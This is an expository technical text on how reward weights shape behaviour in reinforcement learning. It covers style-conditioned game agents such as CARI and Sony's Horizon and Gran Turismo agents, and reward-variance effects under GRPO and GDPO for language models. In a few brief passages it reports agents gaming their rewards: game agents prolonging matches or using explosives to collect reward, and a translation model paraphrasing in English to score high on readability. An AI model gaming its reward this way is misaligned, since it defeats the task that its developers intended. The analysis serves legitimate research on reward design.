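The match lengths follow the intended order, but they do not show which weight was responsible. The aggressive and balanced agents differ in both the time penalty and the distance penalty, and the balanced and defensive agents differ in all three settings, so the time penalty could have produced nearly all of the effect or very little of it. The researchers could have separated the effects by training an agent on every combination of a high and a low value for each weight. This would have taken eight agents, or 24 with three training runs per combination. That is a lot of training, because the final agents trained for two weeks, the equivalent of four years of play.

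Match length is also a narrow measure of style. The defensive agent's mean is a tenth of a second below the time limit, so almost all its matches ran to the end. A patient counterattacker and a fighter that only runs away could both produce that mean. Match length also overlaps with the time penalty, so it is not an independent check on style. Average distance from the opponent and attacks landed per minute would have described the agents' styles more fully.

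The choice of training opponents also mattered. The three agents trained at the same time against earlier versions of one another, drawn from a shared pool. Oh and colleagues trained three more agents that met only earlier versions of themselves, then tested both sets against the separately trained agents. The shared pool raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5 to 75.3 per cent, but left the aggressive agent's almost unchanged, at 64.8 per cent compared with 64.7. The researchers suggest that an aggressive fighter forces any opponent into a brawl, so its experience is much the same whichever opponent it meets. A defensive fighter depends more on what its opponents do, and training against copies of itself prepares it poorly for an attacker.

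The agents were close in skill against a baseline agent trained without style rewards. Over 1,000 matches each, the aggressive agent won 59.5 per cent, the balanced one 63.8 and the defensive one 63.2. The aggressive agent did best against five professional players, winning 11 matches and losing 1. The balanced agent won 5 and lost 7, and the defensive agent won 5 and lost 5. To make the matches fair, the researchers delayed the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds, roughly a professional's reaction time, and gave both sides the same character and skills.

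These are small samples, and two of the professionals chose for themselves how many matches to play against each style. Still, the agent with the lowest win rate against the baseline had by far the best record against people. Interviews with the players suggested that one reason was that people often need a pause between exchanges, and the aggressive agent didn't allow them any. Tests against other programs can therefore give the wrong idea of how much a style weakens an agent against people.

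### Runner, killer and collector

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) changed fewer things at once. They trained a runner, a killer and a collector for Super Mario Bros., a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. All three earn 1 for each new 16-tile stretch of the level and 5 for finishing. The runner receives nothing else. The killer earns a further 2.5 for each enemy it kills, up to a limit per stretch so that it cannot collect reward indefinitely in one place. The collector earns a further 2.5 for each coin, mushroom or fire flower.

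An agent gets the base reward for reaching a new stretch rather than for every step to the right, so it can turn back for a coin without losing reward. The three agents also have the same network design and learning settings, so the killer and the runner differ only in one reward term. This makes the cause of their different behaviour much clearer than in Blade & Soul.

The researchers trained each type of agent on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 computer-generated levels. They tested the agents on 1,000 new levels, each with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. An agent had ten attempts at each level and won the level if any attempt succeeded, so the win rates are higher than they would be with one attempt.

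| Agent | Training levels | Levels won | Kills per enemy at the start | Share of coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 100 | 9.1% | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Runner | 50,000 | 64.8% | 0.151 | 0.253 |
| Killer | 100 | 22.2% | 0.384 | 0.158 |
| Killer | 10,000 | 82.3% | 0.846 | 0.307 |
| Killer | 50,000 | 68.0% | 0.747 | 0.247 |
| Collector | 100 | 20.2% | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| Collector | 50,000 | 85.5% | 0.321 | 0.845 |

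The killer killed the most enemies and the collector gathered the most coins, even after training on only 100 levels, when the agents rarely finished. But the strength of a style varied with the number of training levels. At the same weight, the killer's kill ratio more than doubled between 100 and 10,000 levels, then fell at 50,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest that it fell because the total amount of training was fixed, so an agent with more levels played each one less often, and fighting enemies may take more practice than running past them.

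Surprisingly, the killer and the collector both won more levels than the runner and got further through them on average, even though adding a style bonus cannot raise the best achievable base reward. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because taking the best of ten attempts favours an agent whose attempts vary widely. If the scoring does not explain the whole gap, the runner must not have learned the best policy for its own reward, at least on new levels. The bonuses may have helped the other two agents learn by giving them more frequent feedback.

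The runner's style is also the hardest to confirm. The agent's episodes were on average 117 steps shorter than the killer's and 187 steps shorter than the collector's, but it also failed most often, and early deaths shorten episodes. The researchers therefore considered episode length together with win rate and progress.

None of the three agents moved like a person. In situations recorded from human games, the agent's most likely action matched the person's only 1.5 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained the agents further on recordings of people playing. A second network learns to tell human actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the more strongly that network classifies its actions as human. This imitation reward is added to the sum with a weight of 1.2 for the runner, 2.9 for the killer and 2.5 for the collector.

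Agreement with human actions rose to 39 per cent for the runner and the collector, but only to 19 per cent for the killer, despite its larger imitation weight. The agents largely kept their styles. In tests with five lives, the killer's kill ratio was 1.109 (it can exceed 1 because enemies can reappear) and the collector gathered 91.5 per cent of the coins. Agents trained on the imitation reward alone matched human actions more often, at 40 per cent on average, but their styles were less distinct, partly because the recordings for the three styles overlapped. Matching individual actions is a strict and narrow test, since two people with the same style can still press different buttons at a given moment.

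### Searching over weights and selecting by behaviour

In the Blade & Soul and Mario studies, people chose the weights and then checked what style the agents had learned. A search can instead try many sets of weights and keep the agents whose measured behaviour is useful. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2019) did this in *Diverse Behavior Is What Game AI Needs*, using a fight between a fragile wizard and a sturdy fighter in the commercial online game Treacherous Water Online. The agent plays the wizard, and its reward has terms for winning, attacking and avoiding the opponent.

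The search maintains a population of agents, each with its own network and reward weights. In every round, it combines and randomly alters both the networks and the reward weights, trains the new agents by reinforcement learning, and measures how they play. It first keeps the agents that no other agent beats on both aggression and defensiveness. It then fills the remaining places from the next-best group, preferring agents whose styles differ from their neighbours'. To protect skill, the algorithm compares win rates first and considers style only when two agents have won equally often. Each win rate is based on ten runs, so ties are common enough for style to matter.

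The researchers compared the results with those of agents whose weights experienced game designers had tuned by hand. Aggression here means how quickly the agent defeats its opponent, and defensiveness means how long it spends avoiding the opponent.

| Weights from | Intended style | Win rate | Aggression | Defensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Aggressive | 100% | 0.955 | 0.032 |
| Search | Mixed | 100% | 0.685 | 0.632 |
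| Search | Defensive | 100% | 0.048 | 0.993 |
| Designers | Aggressive | 23.3% | 0.891 | 0.136 |
| Designers | Mixed | 76.0% | 0.188 | 0.916 |
| Designers | Defensive | 63.3% | 0.164 | 0.938 |

The designers' aggressive agent lost more than three quarters of its fights, and their mixed agent was almost indistinguishable from their defensive one. Behaviour can jump past a middle style as a weight changes, which makes one hard to find by hand. Selecting agents by behaviour helps because an agent stays in the population for how it plays, even if it isn't optimal for its own reward.

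However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because agents in the population inherit partly trained networks. Their skill may come from longer training under a succession of different rewards. Training a new agent from scratch with the final weights might give a different result. The high style scores are also unsurprising, since the search selected agents on the same measures.

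*Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (Perez-Liebana, Guerrero-Romero and colleagues, 2021) applies a related method, MAP-Elites, to the strategy game Tribes. The agent plans its moves by searching ahead and does not learn from a reward. It uses 57 scripts, rules for choosing a particular kind of action, such as which technology to research or which unit to build. The researchers tuned the weights on 11 of them. These weights affect which actions the planner considers first, so they are not reward weights, but the same way of searching for styles would work for reward weights too.

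MAP-Elites divides behaviour into a grid. In one version, the horizontal axis was the number of attacks and the vertical axis was the number of ranged units built minus the number of certain close-combat units. The algorithm tries a set of weights, plays 20 games with it and finds the cell that matches the observed behaviour. The new agent takes that cell if it is empty or holds an agent with a lower win rate. The search began with 11 agents that each had a single weight switched on and 40 with random weights, then made 500 small changes to agents already on the grid.

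This grid ended with 30 agents. Two others, built on different pairs of style measures, ended with 23 and 14. The cells for agents that both built many defensive units and won early stayed empty. This fits the intuition that a defensive army takes longer to win, though the search may also have missed such a style.

Twenty games are too few to measure some behaviours reliably. Perez-Liebana and colleagues retested two agents from each grid over 500 games on a wider set of levels. The preference for ranged or close-combat units held up well, but a difference in speed did not. In the original games, one agent won on turn 39.5 on average and another on turn 23.1. In the longer test the averages were 21.6 and 22.9, so the agent that had seemed slower was slightly faster. Its original average came from only 12 games because it had lost the other eight.

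Each search tested 551 sets of weights, which was practical because a planning agent changes its behaviour as soon as its weights change. An agent that learns from a reward must retrain for each new set. At two weeks each, as in Blade & Soul, training 551 agents one after another would take about 21 years. The agent in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) avoids retraining by taking the weights as input, and covers 20 styles with a single network.

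## Training one agent that takes the weights as input

A style-conditioned agent receives the reward weights as part of its input and adjusts its behaviour to them. At the start of each training episode, the training program draws a new set of weights at random from ranges the designer has chosen. It uses these weights to compute the reward and includes them in the agent's observation at every step, alongside the fighters' positions and health. After training, the designer can enter any set of weights and see the resulting behaviour immediately.

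The idea grew out of earlier work on goals. A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state, usually for only one task. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced value functions that take a goal as a second input, so a single network can cover many goals. A style-conditioned agent replaces the goal with a list of weights. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a network handles new tasks by interpolation. For example, a network trained with health weights of 0.5 and 0.7 has to estimate how to act at 0.6 from what it learned at those two weights.

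### Why the changing reward is not a problem

Learning algorithms assume that the reward follows a fixed rule. If the weights change between episodes and the agent can't see them, the rule appears to change too. For example, the same punch from the same position might give a reward of 2 in one episode and −1 in the next.

Adding the weights to the state solves this. If s is the state of the game and w is the list of weights, the agent's new state is the pair (s, w), and its reward for action a is

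R((s, w), a) = w₁ r₁(s, a) + w₂ r₂(s, a) + … + wₙ rₙ(s, a)

This formula stays the same however often w changes. The game's rules for moving between states also stay the same, and w is constant within each episode. The problem is therefore still a Markov decision process, meaning that the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. A policy for the enlarged problem contains one ordinary policy for each set of weights. The best enlarged policy contains the best ordinary policy for each set, because the agent's behaviour under one set doesn't restrict its behaviour under another.

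One network of limited size has to represent all these policies, so they can interfere with each other. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) trained simulated robots on several rewards at once. The extra rewards improved performance on the main task when the network estimating returns had 2.5 million parameters, but made no difference when it had 0.3 million.

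An agent that can't see the weights has to use one policy for all of them. Its average score equals its score under the average weights, so training favours whichever policy is best for that average. If the designer draws the weight on distance between team-mates uniformly from −3.5 to 3.5, the average is zero, and the agent has no reason to keep its team together or apart. Nauman and colleagues found that performance on 18 simulated robot tasks fell when the agent couldn't tell which reward was active, but that three ways of giving it this information worked about equally well.

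Conditioning does not change which policy is optimal for each set of weights. In the earlier game with three fighting styles, a perfectly trained agent would still switch abruptly from Rush to Defensive as the weights change, and never play Mixed. A real network may switch more gradually, because its output tends to vary smoothly with its input. Near the switching point, it might produce behaviour between the two styles that is not optimal at any weight.

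### CARI: seven weights in a turn-based shooter

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) describe CARI, an early agent of this kind, in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input*. They built it at the game company Ubisoft and first presented it in 2021. CARI controls three heroes against five enemies on a board of 20 by 20 squares. The heroes can move, shoot, stab and raise a shield that absorbs one attack. If neither team has won after ten turns, the game is a draw.

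The reward has seven terms, and the researchers used their own experience to choose a range for each weight.

| The agent receives reward for | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing an enemy | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Shooting an enemy | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Hitting cover when aiming at an enemy | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Blocking an attack with a shield | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Taking damage | −3.5 | 1.0 |
| Average distance between heroes at the end of a turn | −3.5 | 3.5 |
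| Winning | 0 | 20 |

Each term except winning can have a negative weight, which turns the reward into a penalty. At the start of each episode, the program draws each of the seven weights independently and uniformly from a range. Training took about 4,500 episodes and 15 hours on one computer. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, or 1 for winning, there are more than 100 billion possible combinations. The agent therefore has to interpolate for almost any combination a designer requests.

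The researchers compared CARI with seven separately trained agents, each with a different extreme style. Sniper favours the rifle and Contact the knife. Grouped keeps the heroes close together, while Scattered spreads them out. Safe avoids damage, DPS (damage per second) focuses on inflicting it, and Win Only aims only to win. Each separate agent also trained for 15 hours. For each comparison, the researchers gave CARI the same reward weights as the separate agent and had both play the same 500 games.

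| Style | Style measure | Separate agent | CARI | Wins, separate agent | Wins, CARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Stabbings per game | 13.8 | 13.7 | 53% | 45% |
| Sniper | Shots per game | 12.2 | 12.4 | 77% | 67% |
| Grouped | Distance between heroes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 44% | 72% |
| Scattered | Distance between heroes | 17.9 | 16.6 | 26% | 41% |
| Safe | Health lost by heroes | 63% | 50% | 61% | 88% |
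| DPS | Health lost by enemies | 93% | 97% | 75% | 82% |
| Win Only | Games won | 89% | 92% | 89% | 92% |

CARI won more often in five of the seven styles and less often in Contact and Sniper. Its clearest success was Safe, where it lost less health and won far more games. The comparison is less clear for Grouped and Scattered, because CARI's versions of these styles were less extreme. A team that doesn't stay as close together may win more easily, so some of the extra wins may come from following the style less strictly.

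The separate Grouped and Scattered agents drew 38 and 48 per cent of their games. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest that these agents prolonged games to collect the distance reward at the end of each turn. CARI had trained on episodes with different balances between distance and winning, and had learned to collect both rewards. Prolonging games makes sense for Scattered, which earns more for every turn its heroes stay apart, but is a less convincing explanation for Grouped. Its weight on distance is negative, so each extra turn reduces the agent's reward unless the distance term can fall below zero.

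The comparison lacks repeated training runs for each style, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. The safest conclusion is that one 15-hour run produced recognisable versions of all seven styles, while training the separate agents took 105 hours in total.

The researchers also wanted styles between these extremes. They had CARI play 20,000 games with random weights and compared each weight with the behaviour it was meant to control. The behaviour changed with the weight, even somewhat outside the training range. However, each result is an average over games in which the other six weights also varied. That average can change gradually even if, with those six fixed at any setting, the agent switches abruptly from one style to another. To test for a true middle style, a designer would have to hold the other weights fixed and look at individual games.

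### Twenty styles in Horizon Forbidden West

*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, from researchers at Sony, applies the same idea to much larger games. In Horizon Forbidden West, the player controls a heroine who fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six other weapons. Many weapons also have elemental effects, such as setting a machine on fire or stunning it with an electric shock. The agent acts five times a second through a simulated game controller.

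Its reward has a fixed task part and an adjustable style part:

R = r_task + θ₁ r_style,1 + θ₂ r_style,2 + … + θ₁₈ r_style,18

The task part mainly rewards damage to the enemy and penalises the heroine's death. Its weights are fixed, whereas CARI's weight on winning varied from 0 to 20. Each θ is the weight on one style. Eighteen style terms cover fighting with the spear, setting traps, using each of the six weapons, using seven elemental effects and removing three kinds of machine part. The researchers counted 20 styles by adding a default with every θ at zero and one with a negative weight on a weapon called the Skykiller.

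### Practising every style

With so many styles, the agent may get too little practice in each. Relabelling helps by reusing stored experience with other weights. When the heroine hits a machine with an arrow, the effect on the machine doesn't depend on which style the agent was trying to follow, so the program can compute what the same shot would have earned under different weights. If the hit does 100 damage and the weight on bow damage is 2, the style reward is 200. If only spear damage has a weight, the style reward is zero. The network therefore learns about both styles from one shot.

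Relabelling stored experience with new weights requires a learning algorithm that can use experience gathered by a different policy. The Sony researchers used each stored step with its original weights and with four newly drawn sets. Without relabelling, both the win rate and the agent's adherence to the requested style dropped significantly in tests against the two hardest machines. Adding one set of weights gave a higher win rate than adding none, but a lower one than adding four.

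Relabelling cannot supply experience of things the agent never did. Nauman and colleagues studied this limit by letting agents act under only one reward and learn about the others through relabelling. They tested three simulated robots on changed requests, such as running at a different speed or standing at a different height. These agents averaged 0.58, compared with 0.26 for agents trained on one reward alone, but their performance fell as the requests moved further from the original task. The Sony agent avoids part of this problem by also fighting in every style during training.

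How the program draws the weights also affects performance. In 87 per cent of episodes, the Sony researchers had it choose one style, draw that style's weight at random from its range and set the rest to zero. In 3 per cent all the weights were zero, and in the remaining 10 per cent the program drew all 18 independently. When it drew all the weights independently most of the time, performance fell significantly. An agent asked to use the spear, the bow and traps all at once gets little practice at using only the spear, which it had to do in the tests.

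Independent draws can work when the styles don't compete. The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to walk with one of three arm poses and a chosen step length, drawing the two independently. It adopted the requested pose and step length about 95 per cent of the time. These requests don't compete because one concerns the arms and the other the legs, unlike asking the heroine to do all her damage with each of two weapons.

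The weight of the chosen style also needs to vary during training. When the researchers always trained with the exact value they would later test, the results were worse than when they used a random value from the range. A designer who wants only the strongest version of a style may therefore still get better results by training on weaker versions too.

### Styles, wins and specialist agents

The researchers trained five agents from different random starting points. Each fought 19 kinds of machine in three locations, ten times for each of the 20 styles, for a total of 57,000 battles. They set the active weight to about 95 per cent of its strongest value. For most styles, the style score is the share of damage the agent does in the requested way. The score was at least 0.98 for each of the six weapons and 0.90 for the spear. The elemental styles scored between 0.41 and 0.85.

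With no style request, the agent won 99.8 per cent of its battles and did about 70 per cent of its damage with the Skykiller. When asked to use the spear, it won 83 per cent. When the researchers varied the reward weight for using the spear across its range, the win rate fell from close to 100 per cent to 40 per cent as the agent followed the style more closely. This seems inconsistent with an average of 83 per cent near the top of the range. The win rate may drop steeply at the very end of the range, or the researchers may have used harder machines when they varied the weight.

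A sweep like this takes little compute with a conditioned agent, and it can also reveal training errors. Raising one weight alone should never lower an optimal agent's discounted total for that reward term, so a clear fall over enough battles means the agent has not learned the best policy for at least one of those settings. The style score is unsuitable for this test because it is a share of damage and can fall while the total rises.

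Sony's researchers also trained specialists in five styles, chosen because the conditioned agent had a fairly low win rate or style score in them.

| Style | Style score, conditioned | Style score, specialist | Win rate, conditioned | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
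| Electric shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

For the first three styles, the specialists won slightly more often than the conditioned agent and followed the style at least as well. The shock specialist followed its style more closely but won far fewer battles, so which agent is better depends on whether the user cares more about style or winning. The canister specialist was worse on both measures, even though it trained only on that style. The researchers suggest that learning other styles helped the conditioned agent explore or gave it a more useful internal representation of the game.

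CARI's results are similar. Training on many styles slightly reduces skill in some of them and greatly improves it in others, probably those that an agent struggles to learn on its own. Both studies suggest that conditioning can improve skill in some styles as well as save time. The time saved is large, since the Sony agent took about three days to train, and training 20 separate agents one after another at that pace would take about two months.

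### Switching and combining styles

The weights stay fixed during each training episode, but a user can change them during a battle. The policy takes the weights as input at every step, so it can respond to a change immediately. After a request to change weapons, the agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, to select the new one. Its win rate and style score both stayed close to 1.

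A user can also request two styles together. The researchers tested 16 compatible pairs, each combining a weapon or traps with one of its elemental effects. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage of its kind in 15 of the 16 cases, and the requested element did so in 12. In the remaining cases, the requested choice came second. The agent did this well even though it had almost never trained with exactly two active styles.

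The only weapon that came second was the Skykiller, when its reward was combined with the fire reward. The agent did an average of 1,049 damage with it and 1,100 with a bow that can also shoot fire arrows. It earned the fire reward for using the bow, but not the Skykiller reward. When two requests directly conflict, the agent tends to follow the one with the higher return, so the relative size of the weights matters again.

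### Racing styles in Gran Turismo

The same researchers trained agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 with adjustable penalties for tyre wear and fuel use. A driver who saves tyres or fuel can go further before a pit stop but laps more slowly. The agent could extend the distance between stops by as much as 60 per cent, and the most careful settings slowed it by 2 to 3 seconds a lap.

Whether careful driving is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose the tyres normally last 10 laps and careful driving stretches this to 16. Over 48 laps, the careful car stops twice instead of four times, but it loses 96 to 144 seconds on the track. It finishes sooner only if each stop adds more than 48 to 72 seconds. If stops are shorter than that, the user can try a smaller penalty without retraining the agent.

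The agent can take inputs other than weights. To control aggression, the researchers gave the agent minimum distances to keep from other cars and penalised it for coming closer. With smaller sideways distances, it won more races but also had more collisions. A distance in metres is easier to interpret than a weight, and the designer can ask for a middle value directly.

According to the main text of *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, a negative weight on the tyre-wear penalty produced drifting, in which the car deliberately slides through corners. This makes sense because the negative weight turns the penalty into a reward for wear, and sliding wears tyres quickly. But according to the appendix, the drifting agent trained with four separate weights on how much the tyres slip, so it is unclear whether drifting emerged unexpectedly from the tyre-wear term or the researchers rewarded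 sliding directly.

The researchers also found it helpful to train over a wider range of weights than users would need, including negative ones. This discouraged the agent from settling on an average style that partly satisfied both a zero weight and a positive one. A network might blur styles in the same way near the switch between Rush and Defensive.

### What the designer still has to choose

Conditioning removes the need to retrain for each new set of weights, but the designer still has to choose the reward terms. In Horizon Forbidden West, the reward for removing machine parts counted a part whether the agent detached it cleanly or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosives, which often remove several parts at once. It removed more than twice as many parts as in other styles, but the researchers call the strategy crude. Changing the part-removal weight can't fix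 this, because the term rewards both kinds of removal equally. A user could add a negative weight on the Skykiller, although the agent had little practice with such combinations. A more reliable solution is to write a new term and train again.

The same reward is probably also why the agent ran out of time in 57 of its 1,140 battles against the weakest machine, the Burrower. It won all the others. The researchers think it chased the Burrower in search of the perfect shot, because removing a part earned much more reward than depleting the machine's small amount of health.

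Choosing the range for each weight also takes judgement. For the same kind of reward, the highest weight was 0.3 for the Skykiller and 30 for the Icestorm Boltblaster. The agent already favours the Skykiller, so it probably needs little encouragement to use it. If a range is too narrow, the agent never practises the strong version of a style, and if it is too wide, much of the training goes into behaviour that nobody will request.

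After training, someone still has to find the weights that produce the desired style. *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) concedes that CARI only postpones this choice. It adds that CARI's styles may not cover the ways people play, and that finding the weights for a given human style is not straightforward. *UBCL* (2025) makes a similar criticism. The follow-up agent from Ubisoft therefore takes target statistics, such as the number of shots, as input instead of weights.

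The designer also still needs a style measure that is independent of the reward. Sony's style score isn't independent, because it counts the same damage the agent was trained on. The same request can also produce different play. When the researchers asked for an elemental effect, the five trained agents favoured different weapon combinations, because the reward didn't specify which weapon to use once the effect was active.

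## Why a larger weight may have little effect during training

A designer can double a reward weight, retrain the agent and see almost no change in its play, even when the new weight makes a different behaviour optimal. Raising the weight on a reward term never lowers that term's total under the optimal behaviour, but an agent in training may be far from optimal. It improves by comparing the rewards of behaviours it has tried, so a reward term affects what it learns only if it differs between those behaviours. For example, a fighting agent that receives 100 points for entering the arena collects them in every bout, so it learns nothing from them about how to fight.

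### How much each term contributes

A reward term's influence depends on its weight, its scale, how often the agent receives it and how much it varies. Suppose a fighter earns 10 for a win and 0.01 for each step within striking distance, and acts ten times a second. A one-minute bout has 600 steps, so the distance reward can total anything from 0 to 6. If the fighter already wins nearly every bout, the win reward barely varies, and the distance reward may account for most of the difference in total reward between bouts.

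Variance makes this precise. It measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, while covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let R be the total reward for an episode and rᵢ the total of term i before weighting. Then

Var(R) = w₁ Cov(r₁, R) + w₂ Cov(r₂, R) + … + wₙ Cov(rₙ, R)

The identity holds because Var(R) is the covariance of R with itself, and writing one of the two Rs as a weighted sum splits the variance into one part per term. Dividing each part by Var(R) gives that term's share of the variance. The shares add up to 1, although a share can be negative if the term tends to be low when the total is high.

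In an invented example, a language model answers maths questions and earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a short enough answer. At the start of training, 2 per cent of its answers are correct and 50 per cent are short enough, and the two are independent. A yes/no reward that the model earns with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for correctness and 0.25 for length. With equal weights, length therefore accounts for 0.25 / 0.2696, or about 93 per cent, of the variance of the total reward.

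A term's variance grows with the square of its weight. To match length, correctness needs a weight √(0.25 / 0.0196), or about 3.6, times that of length. Doubling its weight raises its share of the variance only from 7 to 24 per cent. If the two goals conflict so that every correct answer is too long, correctness supplies only about 4 per cent of the variance at equal weights, rather than 7.

The shares of the variance also change as the model learns, even with fixed weights. Once half the answers are correct and 99 per cent are short enough, correctness accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance (again assuming independence).

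### Scoring answers against one another

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each answer a score, its advantage:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Other algorithms compare the return with a value function's estimate instead of with a group of answers.

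For a single yes/no reward, the model's success rate, p, determines the strength of the training signal. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), this strength is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO, and to p(1 − p) in a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Both are largest when the model succeeds half the time, as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also notes for GRPO. A reward that the model earns 50 per cent of the time therefore gives a signal 3.6 times as strong as one it earns 2 per cent of the time, or nearly 13 times as strong without the division.

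The division can also cancel a weight completely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a hard question, all wrong and some short. Each answer's total reward is then the length weight times its length reward. The weight appears in both the top and the bottom of the formula, so the advantages are the same at a weight of 1 and at 0.25. In the invented example, 72 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, and for those groups the size of the length weight makes no difference as long as it is above zero.

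When several answers differ on several rewards, the terms with more variance dominate the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage depends on that reward's covariance with the total reward. If the rewards are independent, the correlation equals the reward's standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation. In the invented example, this gives 0.27 for correctness and 0.96 for length.

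The effect appeared when a small Llama model was trained to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model paraphrased the sentence in English instead of translating it, and this output scored 0.99 for readability.

Some of a reward's variance may be random noise, so a reward with higher variance is not necessarily more informative. Ichihara and colleagues also tested GRPO on a choice between 50 actions with three rewards. All three rewards depended on the same underlying quality of the action, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they indicated the best action more reliably.

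### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) describes another loss of information. Suppose the model writes a group of two answers, and each answer is scored on two yes/no rewards. In one group the answers' totals are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the advantages −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in size. The answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than the answer that earns only one.

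GDPO, which stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, applies the GRPO formula to each reward separately, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. In the group with totals of 0 and 2, each reward contributes −0.71 and 0.71, so with equal weights the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. In the group with totals of 0 and 1, only one reward differs, and the sums stay at −0.71 and 0.71. A final step rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, which preserves this difference. (Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed separate normalisation a few months earlier, without the batch-wide step.)

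Normalising each reward separately can also give the rarer success a larger advantage. Suppose one of four answers is correct but too long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. Their total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage of 0.50. With equal weights and before the batch-wide step, GDPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.63 and each short, wrong answer 0.37.

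But GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction between answers. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each have a total reward of 1, two of them satisfying only one goal and the third satisfying only the other. They argue that GDPO produces non-zero advantages here. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel when the weights are equal.

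It also does not give each reward equal influence over a whole batch. In the invented example with groups of 16, length varies in almost every group, but correctness varies in only 28 per cent of them. Correctness would therefore supply about 22 per cent of the variance in the combined scores, rather than half.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its inputs, and averaged the results over five training runs. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO reached 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. When they ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model failed to learn the format and scored 0 per cent on it. The scale of the rewards may explain this, since correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. Dividing by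 the standard deviation at least strengthens the format signal in groups where correctness does not vary.

### Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.25

Liu and colleagues tested the weights directly on DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. The model received one reward of 1 for solving a maths problem correctly and another of 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the model with four different weights on length.

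The table gives the share of answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, that exceeded the limit. Before training, the share was 85.6 per cent. In the two columns on the right, the model received the length reward only if its answer was also correct.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
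| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. The share of overlong answers rose by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points respectively under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The competition has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so 0.4 points is about two answers. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, though GRPO still kept about 97 per cent of the original reduction in overlong answers.

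The researchers attribute this to length being much easier to learn than correctness. On a smaller model from the same family, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell at first. A smaller weight still pushes the model towards short answers, and once it writes them, little variation remains for the weight to act on. The cancellation in groups of wrong answers probably contributes under GRPO, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after normalising each reward and was also insensitive to them.

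### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward rewards one goal only if the agent has met another. In this case the length reward became 1 for an answer that was both short and correct, and 0 otherwise, so the model could no longer collect the easy reward for length while ignoring the harder one for correctness. A short wrong answer received nothing, a long correct one received 1, and a short correct one received 1 plus the length weight.

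Changing the weights then had more predictable effects. Each cut in the length weight increased the share of overlong AIME answers, which rose overall from 29.2 to 51.2 per cent under GRPO and from 12.3 to 32.8 per cent under GDPO. The effect was still uneven, since 96 per cent of GDPO's increase came when the weight was cut from 1.0 to 0.75. On MATH, an easier set of problems, GDPO's share rose more evenly, from 1.4 to 2.8, 3.1 and 5.1 per cent.

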